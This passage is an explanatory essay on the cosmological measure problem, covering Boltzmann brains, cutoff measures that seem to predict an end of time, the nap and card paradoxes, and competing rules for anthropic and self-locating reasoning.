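If the habitable vacuum decays more slowly than the false vacuum, the ratio in the simple model grows without limit, because old pockets of habitable vacuum come to fill nearly all of space. Having to avoid this case would be a severe restriction, since low-energy vacua like ours usually decay more slowly than high-energy ones. But the model leaves out rare jumps from low-energy vacua back to high-energy ones, which keep replenishing the false vacuum. De Simone and colleagues find that including these jumps relaxes the restriction considerably.

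The resulting condition, given by Salem, also applies to the causal patch and is roughly that every vacuum that can produce Boltzmann brains must decay faster than it produces them. Some measures add further requirements. On Carroll's estimate of the brain rate, our own vacuum would have to decay within about exp(10⁶⁶) years. Whether every possible vacuum meets the condition depends on assumptions about the vacua that nobody can yet check.

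For ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains, the vacuum must decay within about 20 billion years on one way of counting and within exp(10⁶⁶) years on another. The physicist Don Page had earlier reached the shorter limit by comparing the two kinds of observer in our own expanding universe, without a measure that offsets the growth of space. Ordinary observers then stay in the majority only if the vacuum decays fast enough to keep up with the expansion. Such a decay would destroy all life it reached. Our survival so far doesn't refute Page, because Carroll calculates that even at about this rate, the chance of the decay reaching Earth in any given century is only about one in 100 million.

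The test may also be weaker than it seems. Carroll argues that a positive vacuum energy doesn't guarantee Boltzmann brains. In some theories, the quantum state of empty space could permanently stop changing, after which no brains would form.

### Why a theory full of Boltzmann brains undermines itself

The standard argument against theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate is that if one of them were true, I would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain, but I am not one, so the theory is false. Carroll objects that I can't know I'm not one. I seem to have arms and legs and to see stars, but in a universe dominated by random fluctuations, nearly all observers with exactly these perceptions are fluctuations too.

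A fluctuation wouldn't last, so a theory that implies I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain also predicts that my next observation will be incoherent. De Simone and colleagues therefore count the world's continued order as evidence against such a theory. Carroll answers that, under such a theory, nearly all observers who remember having just checked that the world is still orderly are also fluctuations, with a false memory of checking.

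The standard argument also relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA) without the self-indication assumption (SIA). Carroll notes that adding SIA would cancel the evidence against theories with Boltzmann brains, because those theories contain so many observers.

One could avoid the problem by assuming that we are chosen at random from ordinary observers only. Carroll says this "seems like cheating", because it uses a fact that no observer can check to build in the answer we prefer. He thinks we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all observers who have exactly our data. But if the theory is true, nearly all of those observers are fluctuations, so our data can't refute the theory.

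Carroll instead rejects such theories because they are cognitively unstable. We believe a cosmological theory because of what we remember about telescopes, experiments and the laws of physics. If the theory implies that those memories are almost certainly random, it also implies that we have no good reason to believe it. Carroll concludes that these theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", though one of them could still be true.

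Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it disturbing to need a separate principle for this and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. Salem's version of the calculation shows how this could work. We take all observers who believe they live on a planet like ours and ask what fraction also believe that other galaxies surround their own. If most observers are ordinary, nearly all of them do, because planets like ours are usually in such places. If most are Boltzmann brains, hardly any do, because a fluctuation is far less likely to produce the extra information. Since we do believe in the other galaxies, we should strongly favour theories in which most observers are ordinary.

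Salem and Carroll reach different results because Salem starts from a single belief and treats the rest of what we know as evidence, whereas Carroll starts from everything we seem to know, which leaves no evidence to test the theory with. Philosophers haven't settled which is right, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) still discusses what probability, if any, to assign to being a Boltzmann brain. In practice, whichever argument they accept, cosmologists count it against a measure if it implies that most observers are Boltzmann brains.

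### Weinberg's prediction

The tests described so far only eliminate measures. The best reason to think that counting observers can also predict something comes from vacuum energy, also called the cosmological constant. Simple theoretical estimates of it are too large by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. In 1987, when many physicists expected the value to be zero, Steven Weinberg pointed out that if it varies across the universe, observers will exist only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. A large positive value would drive matter apart before gravity could gather it.

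Weinberg's upper limit on the vacuum energy was several hundred times the present density of matter. His reasoning gives no grounds for expecting the value to be exactly zero, since galaxies can also form with a small positive value. In 1998, two teams studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which implies a vacuum energy only two or three times the density of matter.

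The observed vacuum energy is about a hundred times smaller than Weinberg's limit. The limit excludes larger values, but to find out which of the remaining values are likely, cosmologists have to count the observers who would measure each one, and they need a measure to do that. In 2007, Bousso and colleagues reported that the causal diamond gave a significantly better fit than any other proposal. A larger vacuum energy makes the diamond smaller, so fewer observers fit inside it.

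That success looked weaker once physicists included negative values of the vacuum energy, Λ. Salem reports that the causal patch strongly favours universes with negative Λ. Physicists also found that the probability density grows as 1/Λ when Λ approaches zero from above, and as 1/Λ² from below. A typical observer would then measure a negative value much closer to zero than ours. Salem sees no way to avoid this prediction unless both the correct measure works differently in universes with negative Λ and the list of possible values happens to be favourable.

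The scale-factor cutoff does better. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* considers both positive and negative values of the constant and finds good agreement with observation, with a low probability for values more than about ten times the observed one. Pocket-based counting, by contrast, could make a much larger value than ours almost certain, depending on which vacua exist. Weinberg's success is therefore good evidence that asking where observers can exist can be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence for any particular way of counting them, because his limit needed no measure and the more precise predictions vary with the measure.

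### Whether choosing by results is circular

Bousso and colleagues regard discarding every measure that gives the wrong answer as the ordinary way to test a theory. As with the background temperature, each observation tests a combination of a theory of the multiverse, a measure and the assumption that we are typical. The procedure is informative, even though the remaining measures will necessarily give the right answer, because only a handful of simple measures exist and many of them fail badly.

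The stationary measure shows that choosing a measure by its results need not be circular. Linde proposed it to avoid the youngness paradox, so avoiding the paradox is little evidence in its favour. But it also had to predict reasonable values for the density contrast and the strength of gravity, which the repair was not designed to do, and it had difficulty doing so. If choosing by results were circular, a repaired measure could not fail in this way. The procedure does become circular when someone writes the desired answer into the rule, as in Carroll's example of giving Boltzmann brains no weight.

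A harder problem is that a failed prediction doesn't show which part of the combination is wrong. In response to predictions of too many Boltzmann brains, Page concluded that our vacuum must be unstable, whereas De Simone and colleagues looked for a measure that allows it to last much longer. Both responses fit what we observe, and choosing between them would require independent evidence about how quickly vacua decay.

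### Measures in current research

Physicists who need a measure still have to choose one themselves. In *Axiverse Lampposts*, Baryakhtar, Cyncynates and Henry (2026) study axions, hypothetical low-mass particles that could make up dark matter. The amount of dark matter axions produce depends partly on random conditions during inflation. Baryakhtar and colleagues ask how likely it is that a universe contains no more dark matter than ours, weighting each possibility by its number of observers. They acknowledge that this requires choosing a measure, and they use the causal diamond.

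With this choice, the amount of ordinary matter in the diamond, and so the assumed number of observers, is proportional to 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the ratio of dark matter to ordinary matter. In our universe ζ is about 5, and the paper assumes that observers can exist when ζ is between 2.5 and 100. A universe with a ζ of 100 therefore gets about a seventeenth of the weight of ours.

A simplified calculation shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose all values of ζ from 2.5 to 100 were equally likely before weighting. (The paper derives a more complicated distribution from the physics of inflation.) The chance of a ratio no higher than ours would be about 3% if every value got equal weight, and about 16% with the causal diamond's weighting. A physicist might well find 3% suspiciously low but 16% unremarkable.

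The choice of measure can determine whether a theory is ruled out. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* examines models in which inflation produces black holes that could be the dark matter. It shows that typical models of this kind inflate eternally in rare regions hidden inside some of the black holes. New universes keep forming there, and most of those that could support life are smooth only over short distances. If we weight universes by volume, we should expect to see a much less uniform sky than we do, which would rule the models out. But the models also contain a region like ours, and the paper concludes that whether they are ruled out "depends on one's stance on the measure problem".

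Boltzmann brains can cause trouble even without a multiverse. Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, argues that the standard model of cosmology already fails the test because it predicts that our universe will expand forever. Shimon's solution, a minority proposal, is to describe the same universe with static space and growing particle masses. Heavier brains are exponentially less likely to form by fluctuation, so ordinary observers outnumber them. But Shimon also says that no observation could distinguish the two descriptions, and it is hard to see how a change of description could alter the number of brains.

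No one has derived a measure from first principles. Bousso and colleagues expect that a fundamental theory will supply a unique one, and Salem reviews several attempts to find it. These attempts rest on the hope that gravity in an expanding universe is equivalent to a theory without gravity on a boundary in the infinite future. Ignoring very small distances on that boundary might then correspond to a cutoff at late times in ordinary spacetime. The first such proposal supported the scale-factor cutoff. Later work supported one based on a different clock, called light-cone time, and another version gives a third cutoff.

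Encouragingly, the light-cone time cutoff, a global measure, makes the same predictions as the causal patch, a local one, given suitable initial conditions. But it shares the causal patch's problem with negative vacuum energy, and physicists haven't settled how to define distances on the boundary. In 2026, *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* still described the choice of measure as arbitrary, with widely varying predictions, and Janssen still called the measure problem unsolved.

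## Cutoffs that seem to predict an end of time

Wherever a cutoff is placed, it falls within some observers' lives. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010) argues that if probabilities come from a cutoff, every observer has a real chance of running into it, so physicists can't dismiss the effect as harmless. Under the most successful measures, our galaxy would probably reach the cutoff within about five billion years.

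### Why a later cutoff doesn't help

Suppose every observer is born just before their watch shows 1 o'clock and dies just after it shows 2. We would normally say that everyone who sees 1 o'clock also sees 2 o'clock, but for some observers the cutoff falls between the two. If N₁ observers see 1 o'clock before the cutoff and N₂ see 2 o'clock before it, the fraction of the N₁ who don't see 2 o'clock before the cutoff is 1 − N₂/N₁. Such a measure calculates probabilities by counting only what happens before the cutoff, so this fraction is the probability that someone who sees 1 o'clock never sees 2 o'clock, even though nothing in the example kills anyone early.

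You might expect the fraction to shrink to zero as the cutoff moves outward. It doesn't, because in an exponentially growing population a fixed share of all births is always recent. Let Δt be the length of a life, measured on the clock that defines the cutoff. The observers who have died by time t are those born by time t − Δt. In eternal inflation, the number of births up to time t eventually grows as exp(γt), where γ is a constant, so the share of observers who have died is exp(−γΔt). The share whose lives the cutoff interrupts is therefore

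1 − exp(−γΔt).

The formula does not contain the cutoff time t, so a later cutoff gives the same answer. It also describes a hazard with a constant rate γ, like that of radioactive decay.

### How long time would have left

Converting this rate into years requires knowing how fast the cutoff's clock runs compared with ours. In scale-factor time, γ is about 3, so the chance that time lasts until the volume of space has grown by a given factor is one divided by that factor. Space will take about 3.3 billion years to double in volume, so there is a 50% chance that time ends before then. The fat-geodesic measure, which counts events within a fixed physical volume around a single path, gives the same rate, because expansion carries observers out of that volume.

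| Measure | Average time left | Even chance of an end within |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patch and light-cone time | 5.3 billion years | 3.7 billion years |
| Scale-factor time and fat geodesic | 5 billion years | 3.3 billion years |
| Proper time | about 10⁻⁴³ seconds | about 10⁻⁴³ seconds |

The last row is another form of the youngness paradox. Time has plainly lasted longer than the figure given there, which is one more reason to reject the proper-time cutoff. The other measures don't conflict with observation in this way. At the scale-factor rate, time has only about a 1 in 50 million chance of ending in any given century. Under the causal patch and light-cone cutoffs, no one could see time end elsewhere, because an observer would reach the cutoff before light from the event could arrive.

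It is hard to remove this consequence without losing what the measures do well. The causal patch correctly predicts that we live at about the time when vacuum energy starts to dominate the expansion of the universe. Suppose one generation of observers lives at that time and another, equally numerous, lives when the universe is ten times older. The prediction works only if the later generation counts for much less, which it does because most of its members have left the patch. Bousso and colleagues conclude that time has ended for the observers who left.

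### The nap example

Guth and Vanchurin sharpened the problem with a paradox. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two volunteers takes a short nap and which takes a long one. Neither volunteer learns the result or can tell on waking how much time has passed. When one of them wakes up, how likely is it that the nap was short?

For example, suppose that 2ⁿ experiments begin at step n, like the pocket universes in Guth's toy model. The short nap lasts one step, the long nap lasts three, and we count everything up to step 10.

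| Moment in the experiment | Short sleepers counted | Long sleepers counted | Share who are short sleepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling asleep | 2,047 | 2,047 | 50% |
| Waking up | 1,023 | 255 | 80% |
| Three steps after the toss | 255 | 255 | 50% |

The probability shifts between the first row and the second. A short sleeper who has woken by step 10 must have fallen asleep by step 9, but a long sleeper must have fallen asleep by step 7. The number of experiments doubles twice between steps 7 and 9, so about four times as many short naps as long ones finish by step 10. A later cutoff gives the same 80%.

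The third row compares everyone at the same time since the toss, and the numbers are equal again. So a volunteer who wakes, goes back to sleep, and wakes again once three steps have passed should go from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, even though the coin is fair and the volunteer has learned nothing about the toss.

In Guth and Vanchurin's own example, the naps last a minute and an hour. If the number of experiments grows by a factor Z in the 59 minutes between the two alarms, the probability of having had the short nap is Z/(Z + 1). Under the scale-factor cutoff, Z is so close to 1 that the probability differs from one half by less than one part in 100 trillion. Salem points out that the effect matters only when the two durations differ by roughly the Hubble time, about 14 billion years, so it doesn't contradict any known local experiment.

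The difficulty is one of principle. Garriga and Vilenkin (2012), in *Watchers of the multiverse*, report that all known measures, including their own proposal, which follows a single path that never ends, have anomalies of this kind for processes that last about as long as the universe takes to expand appreciably. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox as an argument against any measure based on a geometric cutoff.

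### If time really ends

Bousso and colleagues resolve the paradox by treating the cutoff as a real end of time. In the example above, 1,024 short sleepers and 1,792 long sleepers never wake, because time ends first. Waking up is therefore evidence that the nap was short, and raising the probability of a short nap from 50% to 80% is ordinary updating. They argue that nothing else could explain the change, because if half of those who fall asleep are short sleepers, but most of those who wake are, then some people must fall asleep and never wake.

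One objection is that the interrupted lives are an artefact of where the count stopped. A survey of every clock made on Earth up to today would include some new ones that had struck 1 but not yet 2, and you wouldn't conclude that those clocks would never strike 2. Bousso and colleagues answer that Earth will only ever make a finite number of clocks, so the sample can be checked against the complete set, whereas an infinite multiverse has no complete set with definite proportions. In their view, the cutoff defines the possible histories rather than sampling them.

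This answer requires a new kind of physical event. Time could stop in an ordinary place where matter is thin and space is nearly flat, though no known process would make it stop there. The team offers something closer to a mechanism only for the causal patch. The edge of the patch is a horizon, like the surface of a black hole. To someone outside a black hole, the horizon seems to heat up and absorb whatever reaches it. The edge of the patch may do the same to observers, in which case they would burn up and time itself would not need to stop.

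In Gizmodo's *The universe might have to end in 3.7 billion years*, Bousso explains that his team was not certain time would end, but thought that a cutoff "requires a physical justification". The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver told Than (2010), in *Time Will End in Five Billion Years, Physicists Predict*, that he would sooner question the assumptions behind eternal inflation. In the same article, the cosmologist Ken Olum offers quarks, the particles inside protons, as a precedent for treating the cutoff as real, since many physicists long regarded them as a mere calculating device and everyone now accepts that they exist. But quarks also help to explain the many kinds of particle that accelerators have produced, and nothing comparable supports a physical cutoff.

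### If the probability shifts but time goes on

Guth and Vanchurin accept the 80% figure but deny that time has to end. They describe the multiverse before counting anything in it, using a finite initial state and a rule for getting from each moment to the next, much as repeatedly adding one generates the whole numbers. The result is infinite but fully specified, and it has no last moment. They introduce the cutoff only afterwards, as a step in calculating a limit.

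They compare the interrupted observers with whole numbers that can't be doubled without exceeding a limit N. Half of the whole numbers up to N are like this, however large N is, but nobody infers that half of all whole numbers can't be doubled. Likewise, the fact that someone is 39 at the cutoff doesn't imply that they will never turn 40.

The argument that the two groups must have different members also fails for infinite groups. We can number the volunteers in the order they fall asleep, with odd numbers for short sleepers and even numbers for long ones. In order of waking, the list might run 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, like Guth's reordered list of the whole numbers. Both lists contain the same people, but the fraction who are short sleepers rises from one half in the first to two thirds in the second.

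Guth and Vanchurin call this effect time-delay bias and test it with bets. Results that arrive sooner make up a larger share of the count, even if early and late results are equally common. In the 80% example, a volunteer who settles the bet on waking breaks even if they win $1 for a short nap and pay $4 for a long one. If the bet is always settled three steps after the toss, the break-even odds are 1 to 1. The experimenter, who stays awake, always gives each volunteer a 50% chance of having the short nap.

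The bias could seem to let people influence things they can't control. Suppose you would like a newly discovered particle to have a certain mass. You ask a friend to wake you one minute after the measurement if it has that mass, and an hour after if it doesn't. When you wake, you should think your preferred mass more likely, but once the hour has passed, the chances are even again. Your plan affects only when you wake, not the particle's mass. According to Guth and Vanchurin, the bias affects your beliefs only when you are unsure of your own place in time, and it doesn't change your chance of being alive at 90.

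They give up the principle that your probabilities should change only when you learn something. They also concede that their rule is just a prescription, and they know of no physical reason why it should give the right probabilities. A real end of time would provide such a reason by making the universe finite. Their argument about limits applies only to global cutoffs, since the causal patch is not the limit of an ever-growing region.

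### If no measure is coherent

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, thinks that giving up this principle leads to nonsense. Imagine you are outside your house, and exactly one of its two doors is locked. Because of your place in a specially designed multiverse, you are 99% sure that the front door is unlocked. You also know that in ten seconds you will be 99% sure that the back door is unlocked, though nobody will touch the locks. Then a tiger appears, and each door is a ten-second run away. If you run to the front door, you will be almost certain when you arrive that it is locked, but if you run to the back door, you are choosing one that you now believe is locked.

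Olum also proves a more general result. A machine creates three people every hour, forever, and puts a blue card in one person's pocket and a red card in each of the other two people's pockets. Nobody looks at their card, but the three can talk to each other and know that exactly one of them has a blue card. They can't tell themselves apart, so a measure has to give each of them a 1/3 probability of having the blue card.

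The machine then separates them and regroups everyone into pairs. It pairs the two people with red cards from hour N with the people with blue cards from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. Time runs slowly for those who have to wait, so everyone's own clock shows the same time when the pairs meet. Both people in a pair know that exactly one of them has a blue card, so each person's probability of having it now has to be 1/2. But everyone knew the whole plan from the start, and nobody has died, come into existence or learned anything new.

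In a finite group with twice as many red cards as blue ones, some people would be left without a partner. In an infinite group, everyone gets one. So no measure can meet both of Olum's requirements in this world: that probabilities stay the same when you learn nothing, and that indistinguishable people who meet agree about what they will see. Olum shows that the same problem arises if the number of people grows exponentially, as it does in eternal inflation.

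A real end of time removes the contradiction. Suppose the universe ends just before the machine's eleventh batch. The machine has made 30 people, 10 of them with blue cards. Twenty people have met in pairs, and the other 10, all with red cards, never find a partner. Being in a pair is now informative, so you are justified in changing your probability of having a blue card from 1/3 to 1/2. But this universe is finite, so you can count everyone in it without a measure. Olum objects to introducing a cutoff to handle an infinite universe and then using it to argue that the universe is finite. One could equally conclude that inflation isn't eternal, or that we live in a simulation whose computer will run out of resources.

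Some measures for eternal inflation meet Olum's requirements in simple cases. Pocket-based counting never cuts a life short, so no one has to change their probabilities in this way. But that is only because it counts the endless future, which also causes its problem with Boltzmann brains.

If no acceptable measure exists, it is unclear what it means to say that winning a lottery is unlikely in an infinite universe. Olum takes this as a sign that physics needs new ideas, not as evidence that the universe is finite. It seems right to treat the end-of-time result the same way. Guth and Vanchurin describe a world with a cutoff measure and no end of time, so the measure alone doesn't imply that time will end. Olum gives a good reason to distrust their probabilities, but this doesn't give us a reason to expect time to end.

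### Telling an artefact from a hazard

The end-of-time result shows how a cutoff introduced to make counting possible can be read as a prediction of doom. The cutoff interrupts some lives, and the share of lives it interrupts then looks like a risk of death.

Bousso and colleagues illustrate the difference between an artefact and a real hazard with two finite civilizations, both growing exponentially. In one, births stop on a certain date, and everyone already alive lives out a full life. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. Complete records of either civilization up to some earlier date would include many people who have seen 1 o'clock but not yet 2, so finding such people is not in itself evidence of a comet. In the first civilization, all of them will see 2 o'clock. In the second, if the population is growing fast enough, most people who ever live will die in the impact before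 they see it.

To tell the two apart, you need to know what happens after the records stop, or to have evidence about comets. For a finite population, there is a fact about whether the interrupted lives continue, even if nobody knows it yet. Bousso and colleagues disagree with Guth and Vanchurin about whether there is such a fact in eternal inflation.

Another test is to change the counting rule and see whether the danger changes with it. A comet's orbit determines when it arrives, however one counts the people it will kill. But replacing scale-factor time with proper time cuts the expected time left from five billion years to 10⁻⁴³ seconds, while the physics of the universe stays the same. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) traces this sensitivity to the crowding of events near the cutoff, which makes the result depend heavily on how one draws the cutoff.

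A real hazard should also have a cause. In Scienceline's *The End of Time?* (2010), Olum said that if time really ends, "there ought to be a reason" why it ends then and not at some other moment. Bousso acknowledged that nobody knew whether any mechanism could make time stop. The same need for a cause applies to the doomsday argument, which also bases its forecast on a count of lives.

Survival is informative when there is a cause that could have prevented it. In another of Olum's examples, a surgeon tells you before a heart operation that you are equally likely to have a minor problem or a severe one that few patients survive. Suppose everyone survives the minor problem and one patient in ten survives the severe one. If you wake up afterwards, the probability that your problem was minor rises from 50% to about 91%. The arithmetic is the same as for the sleepers if time can end, but the surgeon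 knows that some patients never wake up from medicine, not from the choice of a cutoff.

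## Whether to assume that we are typical, and what carries over to finite populations

The patient in Olum's surgery example assumes that they are a typical patient, and nearly every calculation so far has likewise assumed that we are typical observers. Some physicists and philosophers reject that assumption, and those who accept it disagree about how to state it. These disagreements also affect finite populations, which need no cutoff, so they matter for arguments about humanity's future.

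### From a theory of the universe to one observer's expectations

A complete cosmological theory would describe every possible universe in full detail and give each one a probability. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, call these "third-person" probabilities, following Mark Srednicki and James Hartle. Someone who could see the whole universe from outside could compare these probabilities directly with what exists. But we are inside the universe, and we can't learn from the theory which of its observers we are.

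To test a theory, an experimenter needs a "first-person" probability, the chance that her own experiment will give a particular result. Suppose the theory predicts 1,000 planets whose astronomers know exactly what ours know, and astronomers on 900 of them are about to discover a certain particle. The third-person probability that someone discovers it is 100%. We need a further rule, in addition to the theory, to conclude that our own chance is 90%, even though that figure seems natural.

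### Four rules

Dorr and Arntzenius propose a "proportion" principle for worlds with finitely many observers:

C(I am F | H) = expected value, given H, of (observer-time spent being F ÷ all observer-time).

Here C is your credence before you take any evidence into account, H is a hypothesis about the whole world, and F is a property such as being in a red room. Observer-time is the total length of observers' lives, so an 80-year life counts twice as much as a 40-year one. The formula is a precise version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If one theory predicts a certain reading for 1 in 20 of the people who do an experiment, and another predicts it for 1 in 1,000, then getting that reading yourself favours the first theory by 50 to 1.

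The statistician Radford Neal proposed a rule in 2006 that needs no reference class. It is called full non-indexical conditioning because it leaves out "indexical" words such as "I" and "now". You take everything you know about yourself, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how likely it is that someone with exactly those memories exists. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give the mathematics. If each of N people has a tiny chance ε of having your exact memories, then

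P(someone has your memories) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is close to Nε as long as Nε is small. Neal's rule therefore favours larger populations in proportion to their size, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) does. Once N is much larger than 1/ε, the probability is close to 1 and additional people make no difference. Dorr and Arntzenius object that in a universe that large, the rule runs into the problem Bostrom described, in which no observation could favour one theory over another. Neal suggests ignoring the possibility of such large populations, which they call "patently unreasonable".

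Azhar and colleagues propose a principle of self-locating indifference. You should reason as if your present moment were a random draw from all the moments, in all the universes a theory allows, at which an observer shares your subjective state. Your subjective state is everything you believe about yourself and your surroundings, whether or not it is true. The first-person probability of a claim X is then

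P(X) = Σ P(U) n_X(U) ÷ Σ P(U) n(U),

where the sums run over the possible universes U. P(U) is the theory's probability for U, n(U) is the number of moments in U at which someone shares your state, and n_X(U) is the number of those moments for which X is true.

In their example, a theory allows two kinds of universe, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The first contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second contains two, one of whom will. Of 300 universes drawn according to the theory, about 100 are of the first kind and 200 of the second. Together they contain about 500 observers in your state, of whom about 300 will have a heart attack, so your chance of having one is 60%.

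Hartle and his collaborators would weight each universe only by its probability, as long as it contains someone with your data. If we also treat the observers within a universe equally, the chance is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%. The proportion principle also gives 67% if these are the only observers and all live equally long. But if each universe also contains the same huge number of other people, the principle gives about 60%, because you are then about twice as likely to have this data in the second universe.

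Azhar and colleagues defend their weighting with another example. A theory allows two equally likely universes, one with a million observers in your state and one with only one. Someone outside the universe numbers these observers and tells you that you are number 1. Each universe has exactly one number 1, so the two universes seem equally likely once you know your number. In the larger universe you could just as easily have had any other number up to a million, so before you learn your number, you should think that universe a million times more likely. A supporter of SSA would deny that the universes are equally likely once you know your number, because under SSA, being number 1 is strong evidence for the smaller universe.

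Brewer and colleagues' rule, full indexical conditioning, multiplies Neal's probability by a second factor:

P(you exist) × P(you are the one selected, given that you exist) = Nε × 1/N = ε.

The population size cancels, so your existence alone isn't evidence for a larger population. As with SSA, the selection doesn't have to be a real event.

Bostrom's incubator thought experiment, in which a machine creates 100 people if a coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, shows how the rules differ.

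| Rule | Credence in heads, cell unknown | Credence in heads, on finding cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion principle | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Self-locating indifference, if one theory allows both outcomes | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Self-locating indifference, if heads and tails are rival theories | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Full indexical conditioning | 1/2 | 1/101 |

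The newer rules give the same two pairs of answers as SSA with and without SIA. Self-locating indifference appears twice because it weights the possible outcomes of a single theory by their number of observers, but doesn't weight rival theories this way. Azhar and colleagues say their rule therefore avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem, because physicists can't make a theory more probable by adding observers to it. But outcomes and theories are not always clearly different. Two rival theories become two outcomes of one theory if we suppose that an earlier random process chose between them. It seems odd that this redescription should change your credence from 1/101 to 1/2.

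### Whether a large enough reference class settles the matter

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales but has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If her reference class is everyone in Wales and the USA, the likelihood of her evidence is proportional to

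N_Wales ÷ (N_Wales + N_USA),

which is the Welsh share of the two populations. If she started out thinking every share equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Suppose Alice's class is instead everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood is proportional to the Welsh share of this larger group, which equals the Welsh share of Wales and the USA multiplied by those two countries' share of the whole group. The first factor is the same as before, so Alice can draw the same conclusion about Wales and the USA. But a class can be too small. If it contains only Alice, the selection factor is 1 and the rule becomes Neal's.

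This reasoning can mislead people in unusual positions. Someone born in Monaco who knew as little as Alice would become 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the USA. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads the few people who get unusual data, and that better background knowledge would correct the mistake.

A more serious difficulty is that Alice's conclusion stays the same only if her beliefs about the two shares are independent. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs are usually connected, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to future work. The connection can change the answer greatly. Suppose that 9,900 other people live outside the incubator, however the coin lands, and you find yourself in cell 1. If your class contains only people in the cells, your credence in heads is 1/101, or about 1%. If it contains everyone, you are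 one of 10,000 people under heads and one of 9,901 under tails, so your credence is 49.8%. Both classes include everyone whose existence depends on the coin, so both seem large enough for the question. The choice of class therefore matters when some hypotheses add people to a fixed background population. Hypotheses about the size of humanity's future do this if the class includes observers elsewhere.

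### Jovians and lizards

The best-known objection to assuming that we are typical is a thought experiment that Hartle and Srednicki published in 2007, which Azhar and colleagues quote. In their example, one theory predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, and another predicts none. Because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth, Jovians would greatly outnumber humans under the first theory. Hartle and Srednicki think it would be absurd to reject that theory just because it would make us untypical of intelligent beings in the solar system.

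They proposed using only what we know for certain, which is that our data exist at least once somewhere in the universe. Azhar and colleagues object that science doesn't work this way. Suppose one urn holds two white balls and eight black ones, and another holds eight white and two black. You choose an urn at random and draw a white ball from it. The standard calculation gives a probability of 1/5 that you chose the first urn. But all you know for certain is that your urn contained a white ball. Both urns did, so using only that fact would leave the probability at 1/2.

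Azhar and colleagues agree that the conclusion about Jovians is absurd, but deny that their principle leads to it. They compare only observers who share a subjective state, and nobody expects a Jovian to have a human's beliefs. They also insist that evidence should be something we learn, and we already knew we were human.

They then change the story so that typicality does apply. Under theory A, 100 million people lack a certain gene and 100 billion have it. Under theory B, only the 100 million who lack it exist. Nobody can tell whether they have the gene, but a new drug for a disease cures people with the gene and makes people without it worse. You catch the disease, take the drug and get worse. The probability of this was 1 in 1,001 under theory A, but it was certain under theory B. Getting worse is therefore strong evidence against the larger population, and in this case that conclusion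 seems perfectly sensible.

Sean Carroll gave a similar objection in 2010, which Dorr and Arntzenius quote. In his example, two theories differ only in that one predicts 10 trillion intelligent lizards on a planet orbiting Tau Ceti. If we are typical observers, we are far more likely to be lizards under that theory. Since we are not lizards, it seems we can rule them out without looking at Tau Ceti.

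Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the result depends on who else exists. Suppose there are 10 billion humans and no other observers, except perhaps the lizards on Tau Ceti. If all observers live equally long, finding that you are human favours the theory without lizards by about 1,000 to 1. But if there are also 10 quadrillion observers elsewhere, finding that you are human shifts the odds between the two theories by only about 0.1%. Dorr and Arntzenius make the same point about the Jovians, since Hartle and Srednicki don't specify how much life exists outside the solar system.

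In the case with no one else, Dorr and Arntzenius accept the conclusion that Carroll rejects. They compare a theory on which any observers are likely to be like us with three rivals, on each of which some other kind of observer is 10,000 times more common than ours. The other observers have DNA with more base pairs than ours in the first rival, have six toes on each foot in the second, and are lizards in the third.

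If we had known about the theories before studying our DNA, finding that it has only two base pairs would have been strong evidence against the first rival. We have always known how many toes we have, but Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason why the order in which we learned things should matter. They suspect that the lizards seem different only because Carroll describes them so vaguely. They would allow degrees of observerhood, so if the lizards' minds are very unlike ours, a lizard might count for less than a human.

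Azhar and colleagues disagree with this use of old evidence. They suggest assessing an old fact by asking what people should have believed before anyone knew it. That works for a measurement such as the shift in Mercury's orbit, but it is hard to apply to being human, because we have never investigated the universe without knowing that we are human. Arguments about AI often start from facts like this one, or from the fact that we live before any large population of digital minds.

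### Whether reason requires indifference

Hartle and Srednicki also say that supporters of typicality commit a "selection fallacy" by reasoning as if a physical process had picked us at random, when there is no evidence that one did. Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment. A scientist makes five identical clones of a sleeping person and destroys the original. The clones wake in rooms numbered by the order in which the clones were made. The scientist also randomly assigns each clone a second number from 1 to 5. The clones know neither of their numbers.

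At each stage, the clones bet on both numbers, winning $10 for a right guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. The scientist then clones each of them again, and repeats this until they have made 100 bets on each number. About 99.77% of the final clones make a profit on their room numbers, and the same share do on their random numbers. If the scientist had labelled the two records X and Y, the clones couldn't have worked out which was random, even by comparing all their records. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the lack of a random process makes no difference.

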